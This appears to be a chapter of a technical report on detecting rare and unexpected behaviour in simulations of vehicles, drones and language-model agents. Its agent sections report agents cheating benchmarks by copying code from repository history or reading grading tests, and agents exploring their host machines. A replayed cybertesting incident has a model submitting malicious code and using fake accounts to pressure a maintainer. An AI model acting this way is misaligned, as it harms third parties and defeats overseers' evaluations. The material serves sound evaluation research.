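Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet found. *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to software testing, treating each type of program behaviour as a species. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new type is

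(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of runs).

This works because a run removed at random can be treated as if it were the next one. Its type is new, meaning not among the remaining runs, only if that type appeared exactly once in the full set.

Suppose 5,000 random runs show 40 types of behaviour, six of them once and three of them twice. The chance that the next run shows a new type is about 6/5,000 = 0.12%, so testers can expect roughly one new type in the next 1,000 runs. A common minimum estimate of the number of unseen types is

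(types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice) = 36/6 = 6.

In the earlier example with 10,000 odd behaviours, about 100 would have appeared once in 10,000 runs. The estimate would be 100/10,000 = 1%, which is correct.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no run has exposed an error, the estimate also serves as an upper bound on the chance that the next run will. Any error would be a new type, so an error cannot be more likely than a new type of any kind. For a single failure defined in advance, the 3/*n* limit is often tighter. In the example it is 0.06%, half the Good–Turing estimate. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for behaviour that nobody has described.

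The estimate depends heavily on how testers sort the runs into types. If they record only whether a car moved or stopped, both types will soon appear many times and the estimate will fall to zero. The estimate also requires random runs, so testers cannot use the archive of a novelty search to work out how often a new type would appear in service.

### Forecasting rare responses from language models

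A company might test a language model with 1,000 questions and then release it to people who ask millions. If none of the 1,000 answers is harmful, the 3/*n* bound still allows a harmful-answer rate of up to 0.3%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to make a more specific forecast by measuring how close each question came to producing a harmful answer.

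A model can answer the same question differently each time, so each question has its own probability, *p*, of producing the harmful answer. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score,

−ln(−ln *p*),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The line relates the score to the logarithm of *n*, where only one question in *n* scores higher. They then extend it to larger values of *n*. On this line, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

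With invented numbers, the forecast might look like this:

| Most dangerous question in | Probability of the harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

The exponent halves at each step. None of the first 1,000 questions would be likely to produce the answer in a single attempt, but the most dangerous of 100,000 would produce it one time in ten.

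Small risks also add up. If *pᵢ* is the probability for question *i*, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − the product of (1 − *pᵢ*) over all the questions.

A million questions with a probability of one in a million each have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about how to make each of 19 dangerous substances. They used up to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts were badly wrong, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of about 250-fold. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the highest scores.

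Most of these experiments measured the probability of a fixed harmful text or keyword, which researchers can calculate from the model's own word probabilities without generating answers. This is much easier than measuring how often the model gives useful harmful advice in its own words. The method also assumes that users ask the same kinds of question as the testers and that the line continues beyond the data. The first assumption would fail if an attacker adapted to the model's replies.

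Testers could try a similar forecast for vehicles by running each scenario with many random seeds to estimate its probability of failure. But a simulator doesn't output this probability directly, so measuring one as low as 10⁻⁸ would take hundreds of millions of runs.

### Why full coverage does not give a risk

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after developers have taken their safety measures. Zhao and colleagues argue that even 100% coverage leaves this risk unknown, because coverage measures which parts of the scenario space the tests reached, not how often the system will fail there.

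If a scenario space is divided into 100 equally common cells and the system passes one random run in each, coverage is 100%, but the failure rate could still be about 3%. Merging the cells into 50 larger ones would leave coverage at 100%, and splitting each original cell into ten would reduce it to 10%, even though the evidence about the system would be the same in all three cases.

Fixing many faults may not reduce the risk much. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Adams of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A search designed for high coverage might find hundreds of such faults and miss one that causes a failure every few years.

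Risk-weighted methods deal with part of this objection by including how often each situation occurs. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, calculate

risk = (encounters per hour) × (probability of a crash per encounter).

The encounters come from 63 hours of driving on a fixed route in the Netherlands, and the simulated system is a basic adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. The calculation assumes the driver never intervenes. The last column gives the estimate and its standard deviation.

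| Situation | Encounters per hour | Crash probability | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 0.73% | 0.151 ± 0.033 |
| Another car cuts in | 4.7 | 0.19% | 0.009 ± 0.007 |
| Approaching a slower car | 4.6 | 0.92% | 0.042 ± 0.024 |

Approaching a slower car is the most dangerous situation per encounter, but a braking car ahead causes the most crashes because it is common. A coverage percentage would not distinguish between the two situations.

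The method can also show whether more simulation would help. For braking cars, the limited driving data contributed a standard deviation of 0.152 percentage points to the crash probability, while the limited number of simulations contributed 0.013. The squares of independent uncertainties add, so an infinite number of simulations would have reduced the total uncertainty by less than 1%. More driving data would have helped far more. Just before the 37th hour, a single recording of a car closing fast on a slow one noticeably raised the estimated risk of that situation.

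These calculations cover variation within three known types of situation. De Gelder and Op den Camp do not settle whether other types are missing, but suggest checking with the coupon-collector test or estimates of unseen species. The calculations also depend on an accurate simulator. If a simulator error made every crash avoidable, the estimated risk would be low and its uncertainty would appear small.

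The car standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction and requires developers to evaluate the residual risk from both known and unknown scenarios. In its example, automatic emergency braking must not activate without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If drivers had one such collision per million kilometres, a car would have to travel three million kilometres without a false activation to show with 95% confidence that it meets this target.

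*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce the road driving needed for safety validation. Several of these methods looked promising, but all had substantial shortcomings or missing steps, and none could fully replace driving in the field.

### Deciding when to stop

Companies have no agreed point at which to stop testing. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test driverless vehicles, each at a different company. None described an established method for deciding when scenario coverage or realism was sufficient. They relied on requirements, coverage figures, mileage targets and engineering experience, and sometimes on how much time and money remained. One interviewee whose company organises its evidence into formal safety arguments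 still found it difficult to define "safe enough".

Nine interviews are too few to show how common each practice is, and the researchers found seven of the interviewees through their own contacts. But the interviewees worked in six countries, mostly at large companies, so the lack of a reliable rule is unlikely to be a local problem.

A common idea is to stop testing when new runs no longer reveal anything new. Cui and colleagues propose stopping when, over a recent series of runs, valid coverage has grown little, few new kinds of valid failure have appeared, and the confidence interval for the failure rate has been narrow. They also require that the proportion of simulator faults be low and that every required condition has been tested.

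Testers can easily go many runs without finding a new kind of failure by chance, even when some remain undiscovered. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of not appearing in 500 random runs. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, their rule ended testing after 66 runs. Even if those runs had been random and free of failures, testers could only have concluded that an unseen failure occurs in less than about 4.5% of runs.

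For a failure defined in advance, testers can instead choose the highest acceptable failure rate and the confidence they want, then calculate how many runs they need before they start. Repeated attempts make it more likely that a system that fails too often will pass. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 3,000 runs without a failure. If its developers submit ten versions and none of their changes lowers the failure rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one version will pass. Testers should therefore report every attempt and require more failure-free runs after each failed one.

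Testers cannot do such a calculation for behaviour that nobody has defined. They can set a target for the Good–Turing estimate, such as fewer than one new type per 10,000 random runs, but they still have to decide which differences between runs count as a new type.

### Factors left out of the model

Every measure in this section depends on a list of factors, types or behaviours that somebody has chosen. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of a system whose response depends on the colour of the vehicle in front. A complete scenario must then describe that colour, but developers may not know that the system responds to it.

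Suppose all the other vehicles in the simulator are white, and the car under test often fails to detect black vehicles at night. The runs could cover every combination of the listed speeds, distances and lighting levels without revealing this problem. A million random runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 3 in a million, but only for a world in which all the other vehicles are white. The Good–Turing estimate could also be zero, because it would be based on the same runs.

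Real recordings help only if they contain the missing factor. Roßberg and colleagues used motorway data that describe each scenario by the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles over three seconds. Fog would affect these data only by changing how people drove, and a failed brake light might not affect them at all. Adding more recordings would not enable their test to identify either one as a new type of scenario.

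A simulation of the San Francisco power cut would have the same fault if it didn't limit the assistants' time. After 30,000 runs without a backlog, testers would conclude that a backlog was rarer than 1 in 10,000, and more runs would lower that figure. Only evidence from outside the simulation could correct them, such as records showing that answers had slowed in an earlier, smaller outage.

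## Finding unexpected responses in the results

Thousands of runs produce far more traces than anyone can read. A program can check every trace against a list of rules, but it will miss unexpected behaviour that the rules don't cover. Researchers use the term *oracle problem* for the difficulty of deciding automatically whether a response was acceptable.

### What rules miss

Unexpected responses are harder to identify in robots. *Automated Testing of Robotic and Cyberphysical Systems* (Afzal, 2021) points out that, because of noise in sensors and motors, many slightly different responses to a command are correct. The right response also depends on circumstances. For example, a drone with a nearly empty battery may correctly refuse to fly to a waypoint.

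Rules can also flag correct behaviour. Afzal describes an experiment in which experts wrote three rules for a drone, one of which limited its velocity to 20 metres per second. About 70% of the traces that broke the rules were correct.

A judge model has a similar weakness. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent searching a code repository's history, where it could find the answer to its task. The judge called this "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report explaining the trick.

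Testers can work around the oracle problem by comparing each run with a reference such as the other runs, a prediction or an earlier version of the system. These comparisons identify runs for a person to examine, but they do not show whether a response is acceptable.

### Outliers on simple measures

The easiest method is to calculate a few numbers for each run, such as its length and its hardest braking, and look at the runs with extreme values. Testers who used behaviour descriptors to steer the search already have such numbers. For language-model agents, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting messages and tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's input and output. It also suggests examining runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

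Testers might flag a run if any measure is more than three standard deviations from its mean. In a normal distribution only 0.27% of values lie that far out, but checking 20 independent measures in 10,000 ordinary runs would still flag

10,000 × (1 − 0.9973²⁰) ≈ 530 runs.

Comparing each run only with runs in similar scenarios makes the flags more useful, since a two-minute stop, for example, is normal at a level crossing but odd on an empty road.

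Sometimes only the combination of measures is odd. Suppose the distance a delivery robot travels and the energy it uses have a correlation of 0.9. In one run, the distance is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the energy is 1.5 below, so neither looks unusual alone. The *Mahalanobis distance* allows for the correlation. For two measures that are *a* and *b* standard deviations from their means, with correlation ρ, it is

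√((*a*² − 2ρ*ab* + *b*²) / (1 − ρ²)).

This gives 6.7 for the odd run, but only 1.5 for a run in which both measures are 1.5 standard deviations above average.

Testers can also look for unusual moments within a trace. One method, which Afzal rebuilt for comparison, predicts a vehicle's next state from its last few states and flags the trace if any prediction is badly wrong. It catches sudden jolts, but it can miss a car that drifts smoothly towards a wall.

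MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct the control signals of normal drone flights. When it reconstructs a flight badly, the flight is probably unlike those in its training data. At best, 96% of its alarms correctly identified flights in which the drone's decisions were uncertain. However, a fault that is common in the training flights will look normal to such a detector.

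### Grouping whole traces

Afzal's program, Mithra, groups complete traces by shape. It compares them with *dynamic time warping*, which stretches or compresses time to find the best match. Suppose two drones climb in the same way, but one starts a second later, so their heights in metres are 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 0, 1, 2, 2, 2. Comparing them second by second gives a total difference of 2. Time warping matches each height to an equal one in the other trace, so the difference is zero.

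This comparison is slow for long traces. For each command, such as "take off", Mithra therefore works in three steps:

1. It removes most of the time points and groups the shortened traces by shape.
2. It divides each group further, using the full traces and a faster but cruder comparison.
3. It merges groups whose typical full traces have nearly the same shape.

Mithra flags a new trace if the nearest group contains fewer than five traces, or if the trace is unusually far from that group's centre. It does not need traces to be labelled as correct or incorrect. For a command to wait at a location, it found two normal patterns, both described in the drone's manual. The drone either flew somewhere and waited, or waited where it was.

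Afzal trained Mithra on 2,500 random simulated missions of the ArduCopter drone software, then tested it on 233 faulty and 233 correct traces. The faulty traces came from 24 bugs. Eleven were historical, and the other 13 were made by repeating the same mistakes elsewhere in the program.

| Method | Share of faulty traces flagged | Share of flagged traces that were faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mithra | 56.0% | 74.7% |
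| Predicting the next state | 39.0% | 62.2% |

On a small self-driving racing car, Mithra labelled 81% of traces correctly, compared with 51% for the prediction method. Afzal suggests that Mithra did better because most faults made the car drift slowly off course rather than change direction suddenly.

Mithra treats every rare behaviour as an error, which is too strict for a search for unexpected responses. It makes more sense to read traces from the small groups, starting with the most typical trace in each and the one furthest from it. Testers should also read a trace from every large group, because a common fault forms a large group. For example, if every scenario had 800 cars, dark traffic lights and 20 assistants, a backlog would be the normal pattern.

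Time warping can also hide a delay. A car that stands still for ten minutes may match one that pauses for ten seconds, because the method can pair all the stationary moments without increasing the measured difference. Testers looking for backlogs should therefore compare durations separately.

### Predictions, earlier versions and other systems

A direct way to find unexpected responses is to have the designers write down their predictions before the simulations run, because many strange results seem obvious once explained. They might predict that every car will clear a dark junction within a minute, then examine any runs in which a car takes longer. If they predict a range that should contain 90% of results, about 1,000 of 10,000 runs will fall outside it even when the prediction is good.

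Testers can run a new version of the software in the same scenarios as the old one and compare the results scenario by scenario. Comparing only the totals can miss large changes. If each version fails in 50 of 5,000 scenarios, the failures may be in the same 50 or in two completely different sets of 50.

Some outcomes will change by chance from one run to the next. Suppose two runs of the old version differ in 100 scenarios, while a run of the old version and a run of the new one differ in 130. The update probably affected about 30 scenarios, but these totals do not show which ones. Testers can run each of the 130 scenarios ten times with each version. If the old version passes a scenario nine times and the new version passes it once, the update almost certainly affected that scenario.

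MazraehKhatiri reports that ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged robots, used a set of repeatable simulated tests during a six-month trial. The tests found weaknesses that manual testing had missed, and the company made them a required step before each release.

Comparing two different systems can reveal faults that successive versions share. Lee and colleagues used differential stress testing to search for disagreements between two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, but testers can also look for disagreements in runs they already have. If both systems respond in the same wrong way, the comparison will not show it.

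### Pairs of runs that should match

Testers can also change a scenario in a way that should have a predictable effect, even if they do not know the correct response to either version. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*.

| Change to the scenario | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Mirror an open-air scene from left to right | The path is mirrored too |
| Move everything 1 km east | The path moves 1 km east |
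| Repaint a parked car | The tested car brakes as before |
| Change a customer's name | The agent makes the same decision about a refund |
| Double both the cars and the assistants | Cars wait no longer on average |

Suppose a drone passes 2 metres from a pillar on its right. In the mirrored scene, with the pillar on its left and the wind reversed, it passes only 1.1 metres away. If repeats of the same scene vary by about 10 cm, the difference needs an explanation, even if the drone broke no rule about its distance from obstacles. This test does not work for a whole street, because mirroring it would put the traffic on the wrong side of the road.

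Such relations can expose emergent behaviour that nobody has described. If the cars in a fleet did not affect one another, doubling their number would leave each car's wait for an assistant unchanged. However, in the earlier example, where 20 assistants clear 40 requests a minute, doubling the requests from 25 to 50 a minute makes the queue grow without limit. Testers would see the relation fail without having to define a backlog first.

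The expected effect of a change may be wrong. A slower car should have fewer collisions on average, but in one scenario it may reach a crossing just as a pedestrian steps out. Testers should check relations of this kind over many pairs of runs. A system can also satisfy a relation while behaving badly, as a drone would if it flew into a pillar in both runs.

### Searching agent transcripts

The same methods work on language-model agents, but their traces are mostly text, and there is a lot of it. AISI tested agents based on nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent* reports that a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and introduces a tool called Docent to search them. Users describe a behaviour, and a language model looks for it in the transcripts.

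*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent on 1,634 transcripts from three sets of tasks. In eight cases, agents had found the official answer online. Some agents took actions that would be disastrous in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had encountered an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser, so these failures are poor evidence about the model itself.

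A search finds only what its description covers. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, a model did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks. They read some low-scoring transcripts and found that the agent had refused to take important steps. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals that used other words, so they wrote instructions for a language model to classify them. They recommend giving the classifying model an "other" category so that it can report cases that fit none of the descriptions.

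Clustering can find unexpected responses that nobody has described in advance. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) turns every step of every run into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar steps. A language model only has to name each group from a few examples, so the method needs little enough computation to handle millions of steps. Each run also becomes a sequence of group names, which can reveal steps in an unusual order. For example, if a customer-service agent nearly always looks up an order before giving a refund, three runs in the opposite order would stand out. *Taxi* still needs extra work to handle systems of several agents, which limits its use for finding emergent group behaviour.

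Rare behaviour can go unnoticed in large groups. *TraceDance* (2026) sorted 20,000 agent sessions into 20 kinds of task, about 1,000 sessions per group. Groups of that size are useful for an overview, but nobody would notice five odd sessions in one. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes a newer method that keeps dividing groups of failures until each is specific enough for a developer to act on. Because this method starts with failures, it can miss an agent that succeeds in a strange way.

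Agents sometimes complete a task while behaving in unexpected ways. For *AgentSpy* (2026), two assessors sorted activities unrelated to the agents' tasks into three groups. Agents used irrelevant online services in eight tasks and explored the computer they were running on in five. In six tasks, all with the same model, the agent read the tests that would grade its work. Someone who checked only the final answer could count such a run as an ordinary success.

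Zhong and colleagues compare groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same tasks. Their tool, Hodoscope, has a language model summarise each action without the details of the particular task. It then places similar actions close together on a map and calculates, for each point,

(density of one group's actions) − (average density of the other groups' actions).

An action that every model takes equally often scores about zero, even if it is common. An action stands out if it makes up 2% of one model's steps and almost none of the other models' steps. The tool suggests an order for reading the actions, prioritising distinctive ones that differ from those the person has already read.

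The researchers tried this on more than 63,000 actions from three sets of programming tasks and measured how many actions a person would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating:

| Tasks | Hodoscope | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |

Of the three kinds of cheating, only the one on Commit0 was new to the researchers. The tasks required agents to rewrite code that the organisers had removed, but the original was still in the repository's history, and some agents copied it.

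Hodoscope needs a comparison group that behaves differently. If every model had copied the code equally often, the difference between them would have been close to zero. The cheating was also fairly common. On SWE-bench, 2% of the model's actions involved the repository's history, about 40 times the frequency of a behaviour that occurs in 5 of 10,000 runs.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Like the judge models, a detector of rare behaviour can raise mostly false alarms. If it catches four of the five real unexpected responses in 10,000 runs and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,995 runs, it raises

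4 + 0.01 × 9,995 ≈ 104 alarms,

of which only four, or 3.8%, are real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.04% of ordinary runs.

Mithra's 74.7% precision came from a test in which half the traces were faulty, and it would be much lower on a set where real cases are rare. Its published results imply that it flagged almost a fifth of correct traces. In 10,000 runs with five real cases, it would raise about 1,800 false alarms and catch about three of the five.

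Ranking the alarms can bring the real ones forward, although it does not reduce their number. If a person reads the 104 alarms in random order, on average the first real case will be the 21st and the last will be the 84th. A good ranking might put all four real cases in the first 20. Grouping similar alarms also helps, because a person can dismiss 60 alarms about the same harmless manoeuvre after reading a few.

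Testers can also repeat each flagged scenario with a new random seed. If the 100 false alarms are pure chance, only 1% of them, or one, will recur. If the four real responses recur 80% of the time, about three will recur, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining alarms will be real.

Fresh runs work less well in two situations. First, a detector that flags every run in heavy rain will raise the same false alarms however often testers repeat the runs. Second, a real response may depend on chance. If it recurs in only 10% of repeats, testers who repeat the run once will usually discard it. With 20 repeats, it has an 88% chance of appearing at least once, but 18 of the 100 chance alarms will also recur at least once, so testers have to compare how often each alarm recurs.

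A person has to make the final decision on each alarm. At five minutes each, 104 alarms take almost nine hours to review, compared with more than 800 hours for all 10,000 runs. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of the false alarms, the final list will contain five false cases alongside the four real ones. Having a second person check only the accepted cases would take little time and remove most of the false ones.

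The fifth real case is still among the 9,896 runs without an alarm. Reading 300 of them at random gives only a 3% chance of finding it. Such a sample can show that a detector often misses something common, but it is unlikely to find a rare response. A different kind of detector is more promising, since it may not miss the same cases.

When a set of runs is small and the possible harm is serious, people can help check each one. After an agent created a malicious code change on a real software project during a test, AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the review found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in ten runs.

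### Describing a group of odd runs

Once testers have a group of odd runs, they need to know what the runs have in common. A computer might find a clear cluster that an engineer can't interpret. *Automatically finding the control variables for complex system behavior* (Gay, Menzies and colleagues, 2010) describes *treatment learning*, a solution from NASA's work on spacecraft. It looks for a short rule about the scenario's factors that matches as many of the odd runs and as few of the others as possible.

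Two numbers determine whether a rule is useful. Its *lift* is how much more common the odd behaviour is where the rule applies than in all the runs. Its *support* is the share of the odd runs that the rule covers. Suppose 500 of 10,000 simulated landings miss their target. The rule "strong wind and a heavy load" applies to 400 landings, of which 240 miss. Then

lift = (240/400) / (500/10,000) = 12, and support = 240/500 = 48%.

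Another rule might apply to only ten landings, all of which miss. Its lift is higher, at 20, but its support is only 2%. NASA's program, TAR3, normally rejects rules with less than 20% support because they may describe a coincidence.

TAR3 divides each factor into ranges and calculates the lift of each range. It then combines up to four ranges at random, favouring those with high lift, and stops when new combinations no longer improve the best rules. The four-range limit keeps the rules readable. Gay and colleagues mention an ordinary classifier that produced a decision tree with 6,000 nodes, too large to use as an explanation.

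This shortcut can miss interactions between factors. For example, two robots might collide when they both swerve left or both swerve right. Neither robot's direction has lift by itself, because each direction appears in half of all collisions. With hundreds of other factors, TAR3 may never try the two directions together. Testers looking for emergent behaviour should therefore add measures of how parts relate, such as whether the robots chose the same direction.

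Rules based on a small group of odd runs can also mislead. With only five odd runs, a rule that covers one of them already has 20% support. Suppose the scenarios have 200 factors that do not matter. The chance that all five runs fall in the same half of a factor's range is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, so about 12 irrelevant factors will appear to explain the behaviour by chance. Testers can check a rule by running new scenarios that fit it and seeing whether the behaviour returns.

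NASA built treatment learning into MARGInS, a set of programs that also chooses scenarios, groups the results and maps the boundaries between safe and unsafe behaviour. The paper *MARGInS* (Davies, Pressburger and colleagues, 2014) describes using the programs on 10,000 to 100,000 simulated runs, with hundreds of variables, to prepare a test of the Orion spacecraft's launch-abort system. They helped engineers investigate an unstable thrust, which turned out to have causes in both the physics and the model.

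Rules about starting conditions cannot describe a behaviour that depends on the order of events. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses decision trees that test the whole trace. A test could check whether, at some point in the encounter, an instruction was active while the pilot was responding, regardless of whether this happened in the 10th second or the 30th.

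At each branch, the program tries many questions and favours short ones that separate near-collisions from safe encounters. The questions are logical formulas, and replacing each symbol with a phrase turns them into readable English. The full description of a group is the list of answers that leads to it.

Lee and colleagues applied the trees to 10,000 simulated encounters between aircraft using ACAS X, 863 of which ended in a near-collision. The trees classified 95.9% of new encounters correctly, compared with 93.8% for ordinary decision trees. Calling every encounter safe would have been correct 91.4% of the time, so 95.9% is a more modest improvement than it seems.

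One tree divided the near-collisions into six groups. In one group, the aircraft crossed in altitude early on and appeared to be moving apart, so ACAS X gave no instruction. They then turned back towards each other, and the system intervened too late. In another group, the aircraft crossed before a pilot responded, a pattern already known from the stress tests. An engineer can investigate either description much more easily than a list of 863 encounters.

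### Telling emergence from a faulty part

A rule describes when a behaviour occurs, but not whether it comes from an interaction or from one broken part. To find out, testers can rerun the scenario without the suspected interaction. They can also test each part alone, giving it the inputs it received in the run where the behaviour occurred.

| Without the interaction | Parts tested alone | Likely explanation |
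|---|---|---|
| Behaviour disappears | All work as specified | Emergent behaviour |
| Behaviour disappears | One part fails | A faulty part that fails only on inputs the interaction produces |
| Behaviour remains | One part fails | A faulty part |
| Behaviour remains | All work as specified | A different interaction, or an error in the simulator |

If a backlog forms in a simulation where 800 cars share 20 remote assistants, testers could rerun it with one assistant per car, keeping the usual 30 seconds for an answer. This removes only the competition between cars for assistants. If the backlog disappears, and the cars and assistants each work as specified, the backlog is emergent. If the cars still do not move, the fault may be in the software that receives the answer.

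A test should change as little as possible. Removing 750 of the cars would also end the backlog, but it would reduce ordinary traffic too, so the result would not show which of the two mattered.

Behaviour that depends on chance requires several reruns. If it normally appears in 30% of runs, it will be absent from all of three reruns about a third of the time, even if the change being tested had no effect. With nine reruns, the probability of this falls to 4%.

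Removing one interaction at a time can also mislead testers. A car might be waiting for an assistant while another waiting car blocks the road. If either is enough to stop the car, removing only one will not free it, so testers have to remove both and then restore each in turn.

Davies and colleagues describe a case in which testing a part alone was essential. A simulated flight-control system occasionally produced a value that was not a number. A model checker, a program that explores software's possible states, ran out of memory while analysing the control software. MARGInS could find inputs to the whole system that led to the error, but not the error itself. The team stopped at the first invalid value, took the inputs the module was receiving at that moment, and gave them to the model checker as a starting point.

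The repair of Commit0 was close to an interaction-removal test. When the organisers removed the old code from the repository's history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, which is strong evidence that the score had depended on access to that history. All the published scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so the model apparently went from solving eight of 16 tasks to three. The other four affected models each lost the equivalent of two tasks, which could easily be chance for any one model.

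## Checking whether a simulated finding is real

An odd response in a simulated run may come from the system under test or from a flaw in the simulator. The *reality gap* is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the real world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors it causes. A *false alarm* is a simulated failure that does not happen in reality. *False confidence* arises when the simulation is less demanding than the real world and hides a real fault.

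Testers can check for a false alarm in five steps, starting with the one that takes the least effort. They repeat the run, simplify the scenario, change one element at a time, try a second simulator, and finally stage the scenario physically or in a realistic deployment.

### Repeating and shrinking the run

Suppose a simulated delivery robot turns round halfway down a street and goes home with its parcel. The scenario has 64 elements, including parked vehicles, pedestrians and rain. The testers first rerun it with the same random seed to check that they can reproduce the result. They then try 20 new seeds, and the robot turns back in 12 of them, so the behaviour does not depend on one unlucky sequence of events.

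The behaviour appears in about 60% of runs, so five runs are enough to test each change in the next steps. If a change has no effect, the chance that the behaviour appears in none of the five is only about 1%.

Next, the testers look for the smallest scenario in which the robot still turns back. They use *delta debugging*, a method that removes large groups of elements before small ones. They remove half of the elements, and if the robot still turns back, they discard that half. Otherwise they restore it and try removing the other half. If the robot turns back only when elements from both halves are present, they try removing each quarter, then smaller and smaller groups. When only two of the 64 elements matter, this takes at most 22 trial removals, or 110 runs if they test each removal five times. Removing the elements one at a time would take 64 trial removals.

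Removing part of a scenario can also replace the original behaviour with a different one. Without a kerb, the robot might drive into the road and still fail to deliver the parcel. The testers therefore need to check that the robot still turns back, not only that the delivery fails.

Some behaviour, such as the San Francisco backlog, depends on how many of something there are. In such cases, it is better to lower the number gradually and record the value at which the behaviour stops.

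### Changing one element at a time

Suppose a robot turns back when only a cyclist and a parked van are in the street. It may be mistaking the gap between them for a blocked pavement. Testers can check this by moving the van half a metre or slowing the cyclist, while keeping everything else the same. *Fail2Drive* (2026) applies this idea to whole driving routes. It pairs each altered route with an unaltered one in the same place with identical traffic, so any difference in the results was probably caused by the alteration.

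The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used the same approach to explain behaviour that had already occurred outside a simulation. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

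Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as simulated. If that belief caused the attack, evidence that the maintainer was real should prevent it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident. During long tasks, the software around a model replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. They took a summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the results of the model's tool calls, so none of its actions reached the internet.

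With about four pieces of information added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 pieces added. Six of the seven models in the replay, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they acknowledged the harm. Testers therefore cannot confirm or dismiss a finding by asking an agent what it would do.

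An instruction had much more effect than information. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

In the replay, unlike in the original incident, a model that suspects it is in a simulation may disbelieve a statement that its target is real. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay for this reason, and they think the effect on their main findings for Mythos 5 is small.

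They also wrote 100 varied simulated scenarios to check whether the behaviour was specific to one situation. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and four other models in 0.3% to 8%. Two models never did. This makes it unlikely that an odd detail of the July exercise caused the behaviour, although all the scenarios were still cybersecurity challenges.

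### Trying a second simulator

A second simulator helps most if its builders made different simplifications. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* used three simulators to test lane-keeping systems. Only 47% of the failures found by searching in one simulator were valid, meaning they did not depend on the choice of simulator. Searching in more than one simulator from the start raised this to 70%. These figures measure agreement between simulators, not the share of failures that would occur on a road.

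Agreement between simulators is still useful evidence. Suppose that 50 of 100 simulated failures are real, and that a second simulator reproduces 90% of the real ones and 30% of the false alarms. It reproduces 45 real failures and 15 false ones, so a reproduced failure has a 75% chance of being real. Of the 40 failures it does not reproduce, five are real. A potentially fatal failure may therefore deserve a physical test even if the second simulator does not reproduce it.

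If both simulators leave out the same thing, they can agree and both be wrong. For example, if both treat every road as dry, they can both show a car braking in time on a wet road when a real car would not.

### Staging simulated cases on a track

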